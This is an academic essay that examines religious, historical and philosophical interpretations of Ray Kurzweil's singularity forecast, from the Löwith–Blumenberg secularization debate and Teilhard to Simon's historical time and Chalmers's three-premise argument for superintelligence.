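Reoccupation describes Kurzweil better than the secularization thesis does. His claim about the price of computing is modest and well supported, and nothing about it is Christian. He then uses it to say what the universe is for and how its history will turn out, questions that few people would ask an engineer if religions had not taught them to expect an answer. Blumenberg would not have defended that step. According to VoegelinView's *Modernity and Secularization*, Blumenberg's defense of the modern age does not cover the religion of progress or worldly versions of the last things.

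Many scholars think Blumenberg won the argument, although Fernández mentions a 2019 article by Sjoerd Griffioen that reads Löwith much more charitably. There is good reason for the charitable reading, because Blumenberg's history counts against Löwith's causal claim but not his logical one. A forecaster who promises a good end to history still has to say what guarantees it.

### From Paul to Hegel

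In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman traces Kurzweil's ideas to the Christian doctrine of theosis, which holds that God became human so that humans could become like God. St. Paul wrote that the whole creation groans as if in childbirth and will one day share the freedom of God's children, so in his account the body and the cosmos are transformed together. In 1515 Martin Luther wrote that "God becomes man, in order that man should become God." But Luther also thought that sinners could do nothing to bring this about and depended on God's grace.

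Hegel, a Lutheran with a degree in theology, largely dropped the idea of God reaching down to humanity. In his philosophy God needs the world and becomes fully conscious only through human history. Science is part of that process, because scientists discover reason in matter that had seemed dead. Zimmerman presents Kurzweil's idea that the universe will wake up as a further step, except that our successors will complete the process instead of us.

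Hegel's training is enough to connect him with Luther, but the link to Kurzweil is weaker. Zimmerman says only that posthumanists draw on the tradition "wittingly or unwittingly," which more or less concedes that he hasn't shown that Kurzweil read any of it. His comparison is more useful for showing how much the ideas changed. Paul and Luther taught that human effort cannot save anyone, whereas in Kurzweil's story only human effort can. This reverses the doctrine's main point, so it is hard to call Kurzweil's story the same doctrine in secular form.

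Zimmerman also brings in Hegel for a moral reason. Hegel excused the crimes of great historical figures on the ground that they had to "trample down many an innocent flower," and Zimmerman worries that people who believe they are serving a cosmic purpose might excuse harm in the same way. The worry is reasonable, and it would apply to Kurzweil's followers even if none of them had heard of Hegel.

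### An American line of descent

Oliver Krüger, who teaches the study of religions at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, looks for more recent precursors in his book *Virtual Immortality* and in a 2024 article in the journal *Religion*. By the late eighteenth century, he writes, thinkers such as Adam Smith, Edward Gibbon and Immanuel Kant considered it undeniable that science and technology were advancing faster and faster. Krüger notes that acceleration is useful to a believer. Unlike a law of slow progress, it implies that the benefits will arrive in one's own lifetime and that one's own work for progress will succeed.

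Krüger also questions a premise of the older debate. Löwith drew his main examples of progress from France, where many of its champions were hostile to the church, but many in Britain and America were devout. Joseph Priestley, a chemist and minister, thought progress was God's plan and people had a duty to carry it out with their God-given abilities. Americans in the 1840s spoke of a "manifest destiny" to spread freedom and civilization across the continent. Krüger sees the same idea of a frontier in the singularity, a border that machines will cross on their way to unlimited expansion in space.

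If this is right, the question of whether modern thinkers stole Christian hope hardly arises in Kurzweil's own country, because many Americans believed in both Christian hope and progress and saw no conflict. His mixture of price charts and remarks about God would then be a fairly traditional American way to talk about progress. His Unitarian childhood may connect him to this tradition, since Priestley helped found English Unitarianism. But his church taught children about all the world's religions, and it may not have taught them Priestley's view of history.

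Krüger is less convincing about the frontier, because Kurzweil has another reason to send intelligence into space. His growth curve would otherwise run out of matter to compute with. Krüger also speculates that the singularity became attractive toward the end of the 2000s, after a technical study showed that immortality by uploading was not close, because people could trust a superintelligence to work out the details later. That may explain some of the idea's later popularity, but Kurzweil had already set out his version in 2005.

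### Teilhard and the question of influence

Scholars most often name Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and paleontologist, as the story's ancestor. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published after his death, Teilhard described evolution as rising from matter to life to mind. He expected human minds to grow together around the Earth and finally unite in what he called the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. Krüger points out that Kurzweil's first three epochs and his last correspond to these stages, and that Kurzweil does not say where he got them.

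Part of the link from Teilhard to Kurzweil is documented. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler discussed Teilhard in a book on cosmology. Tipler then used the term "Omega Point" in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He predicted that our descendants would fill the universe with computers, gain unlimited processing power as it collapsed, and use that power to bring back everyone who had ever lived. Krüger thinks Kurzweil got from Tipler the idea of realizing God by colonizing the whole universe. That is plausible, since Tipler's book was well known and came out five years before Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but Kurzweil may have reached the idea independently. Teilhard's ideas were also widespread in New Age writing and in Marshall McLuhan's theory of media, so Kurzweil could have absorbed them without reading Teilhard.

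Even where the borrowing is certain, the content changed. The theologian Michael DeLashmutt's *A Better Life Through Information Technology* (2006) compares Teilhard's Omega Point with Tipler's. For Teilhard, it is the goal of history, where spirit and matter unite in Christ. For Tipler, it is the final boundary of space and time, and God is something that living things become by spreading through the cosmos. Tipler also claims to have derived this from physics. (His derivation needs the universe to collapse, which has looked unlikely since astronomers found in 1998 that its expansion is speeding up.) In Blumenberg's terms, Tipler gave a new answer to Teilhard's question but kept the old answer's name.

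Resemblance alone is much weaker evidence of descent than borrowing is. The order of Kurzweil's epochs is not peculiar enough to suggest influence, because matter, life and mind appeared in that order and anyone who knows some geology and biology will list them that way. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot found a closer parallel. Kurzweil says that the singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly, and in the eleventh century St. Anselm said much the same about the light in which God dwells. But two writers could easily think of this comparison independently, since everyone finds the sun hard to look at. To establish influence, a historian needs a citation, a teacher, a book the author is known to have owned, or a shared peculiarity that two people would be unlikely to invent separately. The idea of a universe that becomes divine at the end of evolution is peculiar enough to be some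 evidence of influence.

### The apocalypse and its readers

Robert Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares Kurzweil's story with the ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In books such as 4 Ezra and Revelation, good people suffer in the present world, but God will soon defeat the forces of evil, establish a purified kingdom, and give the faithful glorious new bodies for life there.

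Geraci finds the same plot in the work of Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whose *Mind Children* (1988) popularized the idea of mind uploading. In their version, people suffer because their bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Evolution guarantees their rescue, as God did in the older books. People then live as software in a new virtual kingdom, where the dead may return as simulations.

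Geraci concludes that these hopes result from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs in the surrounding culture. But he admits that nobody studying ancient Christianity could have predicted that people would want to upload their minds into robots. This weakens his causal claim considerably, because almost any vision of a better future can be matched with an earlier one after the fact.

Unlike most of these scholars, Geraci also studied the audience. He surveyed robotics enthusiasts, recruited through robots.net and elsewhere, and found that 30 percent had read at least one book of this kind. Moravec and Kurzweil were by far the most popular authors. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, many people he met said they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, though many of the older faculty had read *Mind Children* and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science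 fiction. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in the first graduate program at Singularity University, a training institute in California that Kurzweil co-founded. Geraci also describes transhumanist groups whose members call their outlook philosophical or scientific. In his view these groups act as religious groups do, because they give their members a community, a purpose and a hope of transcendence.

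These findings show something Kurzweil's books could not, that the story reached engineers and that some people organized their lives partly around it. They are weaker evidence of belief, since a person can read a book and reject it, or apply to Singularity University to meet investors. The survey result also doesn't show whether readers with a religious background found the books more convincing, as Geraci's theory would predict. The conversations at Carnegie Mellon suggest that people can build robots for years, even at Moravec's own institute, without needing the story.

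Geraci's comparison with Japan comes closer to a test. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in a rock, a tree or a manufactured object. Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first industrial robots, and in 1928 some visitors prayed to a golden automaton because it looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture. People raised with such beliefs might welcome robots as companions and have less need of them as a way out of the body, and Geraci thinks this is roughly what happened. The comparison is the right kind of evidence because it can show whether people's hopes for technology differ where their religion differs. But Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci himself says that the Japanese case needs considerably more data.

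### A Jewish philosophy of history?

In *Posthumanism*, an essay from the 2012–2013 yearbook of New Europe College in Bucharest, Josef Schovanec looks to Judaism for Kurzweil's background, using the sociologist Max Weber's study of Protestantism and capitalism as his model. He finds in Jewish thought absolute laws of history that still require people to act, an acute sense that the world will end, and prophets who foresee danger and protect their people from it.

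Schovanec, who listened to many of Kurzweil's lectures, describes how Kurzweil makes himself part of the history he tells. Kurzweil holds up his phone and compares it with the computer he used as a student, and he reminds the audience that he predicted the fall of the Soviet Union. He warns that self-replicating nanobots could destroy all life on Earth within hours, then presents himself as someone who knows how to prevent it. Schovanec compares him with the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with homemade bombs. Kaczynski also thought technology was leading to disaster, but he offered only a quicker collapse, brought about by a small core of committed followers, whereas Kurzweil tells everyone that they can help solve the world's problems.

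This is a perceptive account of why Kurzweil attracts followers, but it offers little historical evidence. Schovanec doesn't show where Kurzweil would have learned a Jewish philosophy of history, and a Unitarian church is not an obvious place to learn one. Marxists also believed in both a fixed outcome and a duty to bring it about, and Schovanec himself compares the singularity to the coming of communism. He does have one documented link between Judaism and early computing. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend. But that story is about the danger of making a servant and contains no theory of history.

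Scholars have traced the same few books to Lutheran, American Protestant, Catholic and Jewish sources, and the French philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier adds Eastern traditions such as Buddhism. Several of these may have contributed, but resemblance doesn't show which ones did, because the features they share with Kurzweil's story are general enough to fit several traditions.

### What matches and what is missing

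Most of these critics compare Kurzweil with Christian eschatology, so it is worth checking that comparison feature by feature.

| Feature | Christian teaching | Kurzweil's account |
|---|---|---|
| An end time | God ends the present age, at an hour nobody knows. | Human life changes irreversibly in 2045, but history goes on. |
| A transformed body | The dead rise with bodies that cannot decay. | Machines gradually replace parts of the body, and minds can run as software. |
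| A redeemed cosmos | God frees the whole creation from decay. | Intelligence spreads through the universe and makes matter compute. |
| Grace | Salvation is a gift that people cannot produce for themselves. | Missing: people and their machines do all the work. |
| Judgment | God judges how each person has lived. | Missing: anyone who survives long enough can benefit. |
| A transcendent God | God exists before the world and apart from it. | Missing: anything like God comes into being inside the universe, at the end. |

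The first three features are present, though altered, and DeLashmutt shows how much one of them has changed. When Paul wrote that death has been "swallowed up in victory," he meant that Christians die and then live again. Kurzweil hopes to avoid dying. A mind running as software would still depend on hardware and energy, so death would only be postponed. DeLashmutt is less reliable on the technology. He says Kurzweil's whole forecast depends on Moore's law continuing, but Kurzweil had already said in 2001 that he expected it to end.

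The missing features are central to Christianity. Christians blame sin for what is wrong with the world, and they say that God puts it right through grace and judgment. Kurzweil thinks the problem is that people have too little time and intelligence, which engineers can fix. His version is more generous, since nobody is damned, but it has no place for justice. A murderer who lives until 2045 gets the same long life as everyone else, and his victim gets nothing unless someone can reconstruct her.

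Kurzweil therefore has an eschatology, but calling it Christian would be misleading, because he keeps much of the Christian ending and drops the reasons Christians gave for expecting it. This gives some support to both sides of the German debate. Blumenberg would see Kurzweil as giving new answers to old questions, while Löwith would point out that Kurzweil has left out the God who guaranteed the outcome.

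### Does the origin matter?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom." The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who defended a rival theory, suspected that religion lay behind the idea of a beginning. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. This was evidence for the theory, and people's reasons for liking it no longer mattered. Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 can also be tested against evidence, whatever its origins.

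The origin of an idea can still explain why weak evidence persuades people. The prices of computer chips are weak evidence that the universe will wake up, yet some readers have found the inference natural. If they grew up with stories in which history ends in glory, they may not have noticed the gap in the argument. Their agreement would then be little evidence that the claim is true, even if many people shared it, because they would have been convinced anyway.

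This is a hypothesis about readers, which researchers could test by showing people with different religious upbringings the same forecast, with and without the cosmic ending, and comparing how convincing each group found it. None of the studies here did this. Geraci asked people what they had read, while the others inferred the effect from the texts. *Secularization, Genealogy, and the Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (2019), an essay on the Löwith–Blumenberg debate, leaves open what a genealogy can accomplish and finds errors in Blumenberg's work as well.

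The argument also applies to pessimists. Revelation has plagues and beasts as well as a new Jerusalem, so the same upbringing might make someone too ready to believe that machines will destroy humanity. Skeptics who know how often predictions of the end of the world have failed may also err, by dismissing a sound forecast because it resembles a prophecy.

### Denying the family tree, or being proud of it

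Many futurists deny that their forecasts have any religious content. Nick Bostrom avoids the word "singularity" because of its utopian and millenarian associations, and Max More has attacked the mixing of technological hopes with Christian apocalypse. *The Singularity* includes a transhumanist's reply that people have always modified themselves, most recently with implants and genetic techniques. He says they do so to suffer less and live longer, not because they despise the body. This is a good defense of medical improvements such as a better hip, but not of Kurzweil's sixth epoch, in which intelligence spreads throughout the universe.

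Krüger thinks the denials serve an interest, because transhumanists and some theologians both gain from a clear border between science and faith. He complains that transhumanists who write the history of their movement choose ancestors critical of religion, such as Condorcet, and pass over Teilhard. Some theologians, he argues, leave out writers such as Tipler so they can describe transhumanism as a fake religion opposed to the real one. Even if both sides benefit from the border, it could still be real. Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence don't use the Omega Point, so he has no obligation to claim Teilhard as an ancestor.

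Other writers welcome this ancestry. In a 2008 essay, the philosopher Eric Steinhart wrote that Teilhard was almost certainly the first to discuss technological acceleration toward a singularity. He urged transhumanists to study Teilhard, both for his ideas and because Christian churches are powerful and could become allies or opponents. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, expects every religion to develop a transhumanist wing with its own rituals.

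Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, argues in *Humanity 2.0* (2011) and other books that modern science owes its ambition to the belief that God made humans in his own image. People who believed this could hope to understand the whole universe, because they thought their minds resembled the mind that had designed it. Fuller thinks that if humans are just one more evolved animal, it is much less clear why they should expect to succeed or take such risks in trying. He therefore sees the wish to become more godlike as a continuation of what made science possible, and he approves of it.

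Fuller weakens the force of the word "religious" as a criticism, which critics often use as if it settled the matter. But a claim's origin, whether honorable or embarrassing, cannot establish whether the claim is true. Even if belief in the image of God inspired the first modern scientists, their successors have done well without it, and this history does not show whether uploading people would be good for them.

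### Theologians who see only a surface likeness

Some theologians think the critics have exaggerated the resemblance. When Tipler claimed that his physics agreed with the theology of Wolfhart Pannenberg, a leading German Protestant, Pannenberg responded cautiously. According to DeLashmutt, Pannenberg wrote that Christians don't need the "difficult path" to resurrection through computers, because their hope rests on Christ, though he added that life in the universe might develop as Tipler describes. He therefore saw the forecast as neither competing with Christian hope nor fulfilling it.

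In *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, Marius Dorobantu (2021) examines what he calls the "midwife" proposal, the idea that humanity's role in the cosmos is to deliver a superior intelligence and then give way to it. He attributes versions of it to Kurzweil and James Lovelock. He accepts that such predictions descend from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, but finds that they only superficially resemble the views of the modern theologians who seem closest to them.

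Some theologians sound like Kurzweil. Teilhard called humanity "evolution becoming conscious of itself." The Catholic theologian Karl Rahner thought that matter tends to evolve toward spirit, and the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae wrote that people are meant to raise the whole world to a spiritual state. But Stăniloae thought they could do this only with God's help, and that the purpose was to make the world transparent, so that people and God could meet through it. Dorobantu asks what purpose a universe saturated with intelligence would serve and what would happen once it was saturated, and he finds no answer in Kurzweil. This is the strongest part of his case, and a reader can ask the same questions without believing in God.

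Dorobantu also objects on scientific grounds that if the universe favored intelligence, we might expect to see signs of other civilizations, and astronomers have found none. Kurzweil replies that humans are probably the first, though he admits this seems unlikely. Dorobantu prefers the explanation of Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that intelligent life may be extremely rare. That would count against a cosmic tendency toward intelligence, since a single case in the observable universe is hard to distinguish from luck. Kurzweil's prediction that intelligence will spread from Earth could still hold, because there would be no other civilization to block it.

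Dorobantu's last contrast is between how Christianity and the midwife proposal value people as they are now. Christians believe that humans bear God's image and that God became human, so people are "in a way enough" despite their limits. The midwife proposal values them for what they produce. He fears that if this view became common, people might judge a human life by how much it had contributed to the singularity, and treat someone who refused enhancement as morally wrong. The criticism fits Lovelock, who expected machines to keep people much as people keep pets. It is less fair to Kurzweil, who wants people now alive to join the future he predicts and takes many vitamins in the hope of living to see it.

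## Historians on whether the singularity is progress or a break

Zoltán Boldizsár Simon (2018), in *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity*, argues that futurists are predicting the end of the story of progress. Critics who trace Kurzweil's story to Hegel or St. Paul, by contrast, usually assume that it is a story of progress. Simon thinks scholars have been too quick to believe what futurists say about their own intellectual origins. If he is right, some of the standard objections to Kurzweil don't apply, and others become more serious.

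### Better humans, or something better than humans

Simon starts from the idea that a history needs a central character. A history of France can cover wars, plagues and revolutions and still be one story, because France is in it throughout. Between about 1750 and 1850, European philosophers began to write about history as a single process. This process needed a central character too, and they chose humanity.

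Condorcet wrote that humanity's improvement had "no other limit than the duration of the globe." Kant thought that human abilities could develop fully only in the species, not in any one person, and only under a perfect political constitution. On this view, improvement happens within history, depends largely on better government, and brings out abilities that people already have. Simon finds much the same structure in Hegel and Marx, although they had different ideas about what drives the process.

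Transhumanists say they are carrying this project forward. Bostrom traces the movement to the Enlightenment, Hughes calls it the Enlightenment's ideological descendant, and More keeps the belief in progress while dropping the guarantee. Simon thinks they use this ancestry to justify themselves, and he compares it with what they want to happen next. His main exhibit is *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), in which Bostrom defines transhumanism twice. One definition describes a movement for "fundamentally improving the human condition." The other describes the study of technologies that will let people "overcome fundamental human limitations." Simon argues that the first promises better humans, as Condorcet did, while the second promises something better than humans. (By "better" he means more capable, not morally superior.)

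If nonhuman beings replace humanity, the story of progress loses its subject. Simon concludes that between humanity and its successors there is "only change without continuity." In his book *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, he distinguishes a change in the condition of a subject from a change of the subject itself. For example, a town's history continues when the town rebuilds its harbor but ends if the town sinks into the sea.

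The two definitions in the FAQ are weak evidence for so large a contrast. Someone who puts on glasses overcomes a limitation and also improves her condition, and nobody thinks she has left humanity. Some Enlightenment writers also predicted more than modest improvements. An essay in boundary 2 online notes that the English philosopher William Godwin predicted in 1793 that people perfected by reason would live forever, without sleep or sex. Simon could answer that Godwin's people become immortal by developing the reason they already have, but Kurzweil could reply that his do so by using their existing ability to invent things. Whether a change fulfills human potential or exceeds it depends on how broadly one describes that potential, and Simon doesn't give a rule for deciding.

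### Processual and evental time

Simon (2019), in *The Transformation of Historical Time*, names the two ways of expecting change. In processual time, change unfolds gradually, and each stage grows out of the one before it. In evental time, a sudden event creates something unprecedented that nobody could have derived from the past. His favorite example is the technological singularity in Vinge's sense, an event whose consequences human minds cannot grasp. He also includes nuclear war and runaway climate change, because each could take events out of human control for good.

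In evental time, the decisive change comes with the event rather than with the work before it. Engineers might still work for decades on the machine that surpasses them.

Simon studies expectations, so he doesn't need to decide whether any of these events will occur. He compares his approach to studying the utopian socialists, whose belief that society could be perfected shaped what they did whether or not it was true. Success or failure in building superintelligent machines would therefore not settle his argument, but evidence about what people have expected could count against it. Such evidence could challenge his claim that since the Second World War, evental expectations have been gaining ground in Western societies at the expense of processual ones. He supports this claim with examples instead of a count, and he concedes that people often mix the two kinds of expectation.

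He also notices that, oddly, the prospect of superior machines brings back the idea of humanity as a single character, because everyone alive belongs to the group that the machines would replace. Many historians had stopped writing about humanity this way after feminist and postcolonial scholars argued in the 1970s and 1980s that the "humanity" of the old story was really a particular group, mostly Western men, presented as if it were everyone. The revived humanity differs from Condorcet's, which had a future to achieve, in that only the threat of losing its place unites it.

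That observation is clever, but it obscures important differences between people. If only some can afford to merge with the machines, they face a different future from the rest.

### Three futures in one movement

Simon's contrast is clear partly because he works with definitions and leading authors. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds a more mixed picture in a wider range of material. She studied mainly American sources, from the 1960s onward, on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them), nanotechnology, and artificial superintelligence. She identifies three futures in these sources, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar.

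The three futures differ in who makes history. The Promethean future belongs to individuals who use technology to gain unlimited liberty over themselves. In the spontaneous future, nobody is in charge, and markets bring together knowledge scattered among many people, as the economist Friedrich Hayek thought they did. The scalar future depends on adding up the interests of individuals on a very large scale and over the long term. All three ideas are liberal, and Taillandier connects them with postwar liberals' efforts to work out what future liberalism had. They can also conflict, since a person who insists on unlimited liberty may not accept a calculation that sacrifices it for people living a million years from now.

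Taillandier finds that transhumanists expect both continuity and radical change from the transition. A cryonics customer, for example, expects to wake up in a world she won't recognize, but she pays to be frozen because she expects to still be the same person. Her future would be partly processual and partly evental. This is consistent with Simon's view, which allows for mixtures, but it suggests that they may be the normal case.

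Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism*, trace the history back to the First World War. They report that most transhumanists regard changing human biology as a better route to a good life than designing better institutions, which supports Simon. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane was considering such a change in 1924, whereas Kant had hoped for a better constitution. Haldane wrote that politicians had always had to find institutions that suited human nature, but that selective breeding might one day change people's character as quickly as their institutions.

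Another of their cases casts doubt on Simon's dates, because it is as radical as anything in the postwar sources but came well before them. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal predicted that people would begin life in a factory and spend 60 to 120 years in a "larval" stage, occupied "in dancing, poetry and lovemaking." They would then enter a "chrysalis" stage and receive mechanical senses and limbs. In the distant future, post-human beings would colonize the solar system. Bernal's insect comparison also implies continuity, since a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes are the same animal.

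### Or more of the present?

Other scholars doubt that much in the predicted future is new. Nyirkos (2025), in *Historical periodization, the end of history, and the future of transhumanism*, compares Kurzweil's six epochs with the scheme of Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot in Calabria. Joachim divided history into an age of the Father, when people lived under law; an age of the Son, when they lived under grace; and a coming age of the Holy Spirit, when they would understand God directly and no longer need priests or books. His followers allowed the second age 42 generations of 30 years each, and so expected the third to begin in 1260.

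Nyirkos also reduces Kurzweil's epochs to three: a prehistory that leads up to human beings, a transition in which they merge with something beyond them, and a last age in which the whole world becomes spiritual. He notes that Kurzweil, like Joachim's followers, calculates that the last age will begin soon but not immediately. He thinks exponential growth makes no difference to the comparison because it changes only the speed of history, not its direction.

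The threefold pattern proves little, since anyone who predicts a great change can divide time into before, during and after. Nyirkos himself warns that having a past, a present and a future does not make someone a follower of Joachim. The comparison of methods is more interesting, but the number of generations in the Bible has no effect on when anything happens. The price of computing does affect what engineers can build, so Kurzweil is at least tracking something relevant, though he may have the date wrong.

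Nyirkos's more original suggestion draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who studied American democracy in the 1830s. Tocqueville described a society that was agitated but monotonous. People constantly changed their jobs, homes and fortunes, but nearly all wanted the same things, above all money. He wrote that "only the name of the actors is different; the play is the same." Nyirkos finds this monotony in Kurzweil's politics. Kurzweil predicts minds far beyond our own but says they will reflect our values, such as liberty, tolerance and respect for diversity. He says little about how they would govern themselves.

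Tocqueville also expected democratic citizens to become pantheists. He argued that people who are all alike get used to thinking about the species instead of the individual, and eventually reject even the division between God and the world. Kurzweil's prediction that the universe will wake up fits this closely. It isn't strong evidence for Tocqueville's explanation, though, because the Stoics were pantheists without democracy, under kings and emperors.

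Nyirkos infers from this lack of new political ideas that transhumanists are unlikely to create a thoroughly new world. That doesn't follow. The people who built the first steam engines helped to create industrial society without having a theory of it. The monotony does show a gap in Kurzweil's account, though. If the machines are as different from us as he says, he needs a reason to expect that they will keep our values, and if they do keep them, much of life after 2045 will be less strange than he suggests.

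Tedesco and Costa (2022) offer a similar reading from Brazil in *Um Profeta Da Velocidade* ("A Prophet of Speed"). They call Kurzweil a prophet of "updatism," a term they take from the historians Valdei Araujo and Mateus Pereira. In updatism, the future is an improved copy of the present, a "present 2.0," but not different in kind. Change never stops and nobody can alter its direction, so individuals are free only to keep themselves up to date.

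Tedesco and Costa have good evidence for this. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil compares nostalgia for carbon-based bodies to nostalgia for vinyl records. He predicts that by 2099 people without neural implants will be unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with people who have them. In his account, someone who dislikes this future can only regret it. Tedesco and Costa also think Kurzweil presents his own life as a small model of world history. He timed his inventions to fit the future, and he invites everyone else to adapt to it in the same way.

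"Present 2.0" describes Kurzweil's gadgets better than his larger predictions, such as an end to death, which would be hard to call an update. Tedesco and Costa themselves quote his definition of the singularity as a period that changes human life irreversibly. They also cite a 2018 list of forecasts from Kurzweil's Singularity University. Most of the forecasts are updates, such as robots doing housework in 2022 and frequent trips to Mars beginning in 2024, but the last is a break, a world in 2038 that nobody would recognize.

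### A smooth curve and a lost character

Kurzweil also describes the singularity as both progress and a break. His growth curve is continuous, yet in 2001 he called the singularity a rupture in human history, meaning a rupture for people who remain unenhanced. This is coherent, because a steady process can have a sudden effect, as when a river rising a centimeter an hour reaches a doorstep and floods the house.

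Whether Kurzweil is describing progress or a break in Simon's sense depends on whether the central character survives, not on the shape of the curve. Kurzweil, who counts the machines as part of human civilization, says that it does. As Tedesco and Costa read him, the wish to go beyond every limit is what makes people human. On that definition, anything better than human that people turned themselves into would also be a better human. So by his own account Kurzweil is telling a story of progress, and the usual critics have understood him correctly.

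However, Kurzweil could be wrong about the character of the future he predicts. If a person's pattern running on a computer is only a copy of her, or if the machines pursue their own goals, what he calls progress would be a break. The criticisms are therefore worth assessing separately in each case.

If the singularity is progress, Lyotard's objection to grand narratives applies in full, and critics can ask, as Löwith did, what guarantees a good ending.

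If the singularity is a break, the charge that Kurzweil has hidden a goal in history is much weaker. Someone can expect machines to replace people without believing that this was history's goal, just as a geologist can expect an earthquake. But the appeal to the Enlightenment becomes much harder to defend, because anyone making it would be seeking public support in the name of human progress while working toward an event that ends humanity's part in history. This is the most useful result of Simon's argument for Kurzweil's critics, and it doesn't depend on Simon's claims about postwar culture.

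The religious comparison also changes if the singularity is a break rather than progress. Simon rejects Löwith's thesis for much the same reason as Blumenberg did, that Christians did not expect the Last Judgment to grow out of human affairs. That objection is reasonable when applied to progress, but a sudden event that ends the human era resembles the Last Judgment more than Condorcet's slow improvement did. The main remaining difference is that people, not God, would cause the event.

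Criticism of the inevitability claim holds up on both readings, since both an event and a process can be called inevitable. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* uses Karl Popper's distinction between technological prediction and prophecy. An engineer predicts what will happen if people take certain steps, for example, that a shelter built a certain way will survive a storm, while a prophet foretells a storm that nobody can prevent. The essay places the singularity on the border between the two, because it would be a product of human ingenuity and would also show the permanent limits of human reason. Kurzweil makes a technological prediction when he says what a given amount of computing will make possible, and a prophecy when he says that people are bound to build it.

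### What a movement can show about an author

Simon's case against transhumanism rests on Bostrom, More, Hughes and Fuller, not on Kurzweil, and a movement can hold contradictory beliefs even if none of its members does. If one transhumanist wants people to be healthier in old age and another wants to become a machine, a document written for both will include both goals. The tension that Simon finds in the FAQ could therefore be a disagreement among its readers, and showing that Kurzweil shares it would require evidence from his own books.

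A history of transhumanism can show which of an author's ideas belong together and which he could have done without, which a close reading of his work alone can't. Bell and Taillandier used published works, Fereidoun Esfandiary's papers and the archived emails of the Extropians, the group around More. They found that transhumanism moved from socialism toward liberalism, from Britain to the United States, and from biology toward computing. Haldane and Bernal thought that abolishing capitalism was a necessary step toward transforming humanity, so Nyirkos is mistaken if he takes capitalism to be a fixed part of the transhumanist vision. Kurzweil relies on investors to keep his curve rising, but the hope of going beyond the human is older than that argument.

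## Philosophers of mind and futurists who restate the forecast without purpose

Kurzweil's forecast can also be made without his story about the universe. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, made the fullest attempt to separate the two in a 2010 article, *The Singularity*. (Michael Zimmerman's essay on Paul and Hegel has the same title.) Chalmers argued that superintelligence is coming, but he did not appeal to a law of history or promise a good outcome. He also numbered his premises, so an opponent would have to say which one was false.

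### Three premises

Chalmers defines three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as he or she is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

1. Barring defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon, barring defeaters.
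3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon, barring defeaters.

It follows that AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater prevents it. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He thought the main difficulty was finding the right algorithms, so he put little trust in forecasts based on hardware and did not rely on the hardware evidence Kurzweil favored.

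Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. The researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the second argument. Only creatures that have evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve, so our own existence is little evidence about the odds. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role.

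The second premise requires people to build the first AI by what Chalmers calls an "extendible" method, one that engineers can improve to get a more intelligent result. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving children does not make them more intelligent. Copying a brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent either. Chalmers gives machine learning as an example of an extendible method. This part of the argument has held up well, because developers use machine learning to train today's language models and have kept getting more capable models by improving the training.

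### Does each machine design a better one?

The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. It rests on an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

How far machine intelligence can grow depends on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. Suppose every machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the newest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the machines keep improving forever without ever becoming more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first.

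A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley remarked that Good's argument might also apply to teaching, and Chalmers developed the remark into something like a parody. If people could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, she could train an even better one, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, presumably because there is a limit to what a pupil's brain can take in. Chalmers thinks designing machines may be different, but he takes the comparison seriously.

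Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He observes that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so the example doesn't show that intelligence and design ability rise together.

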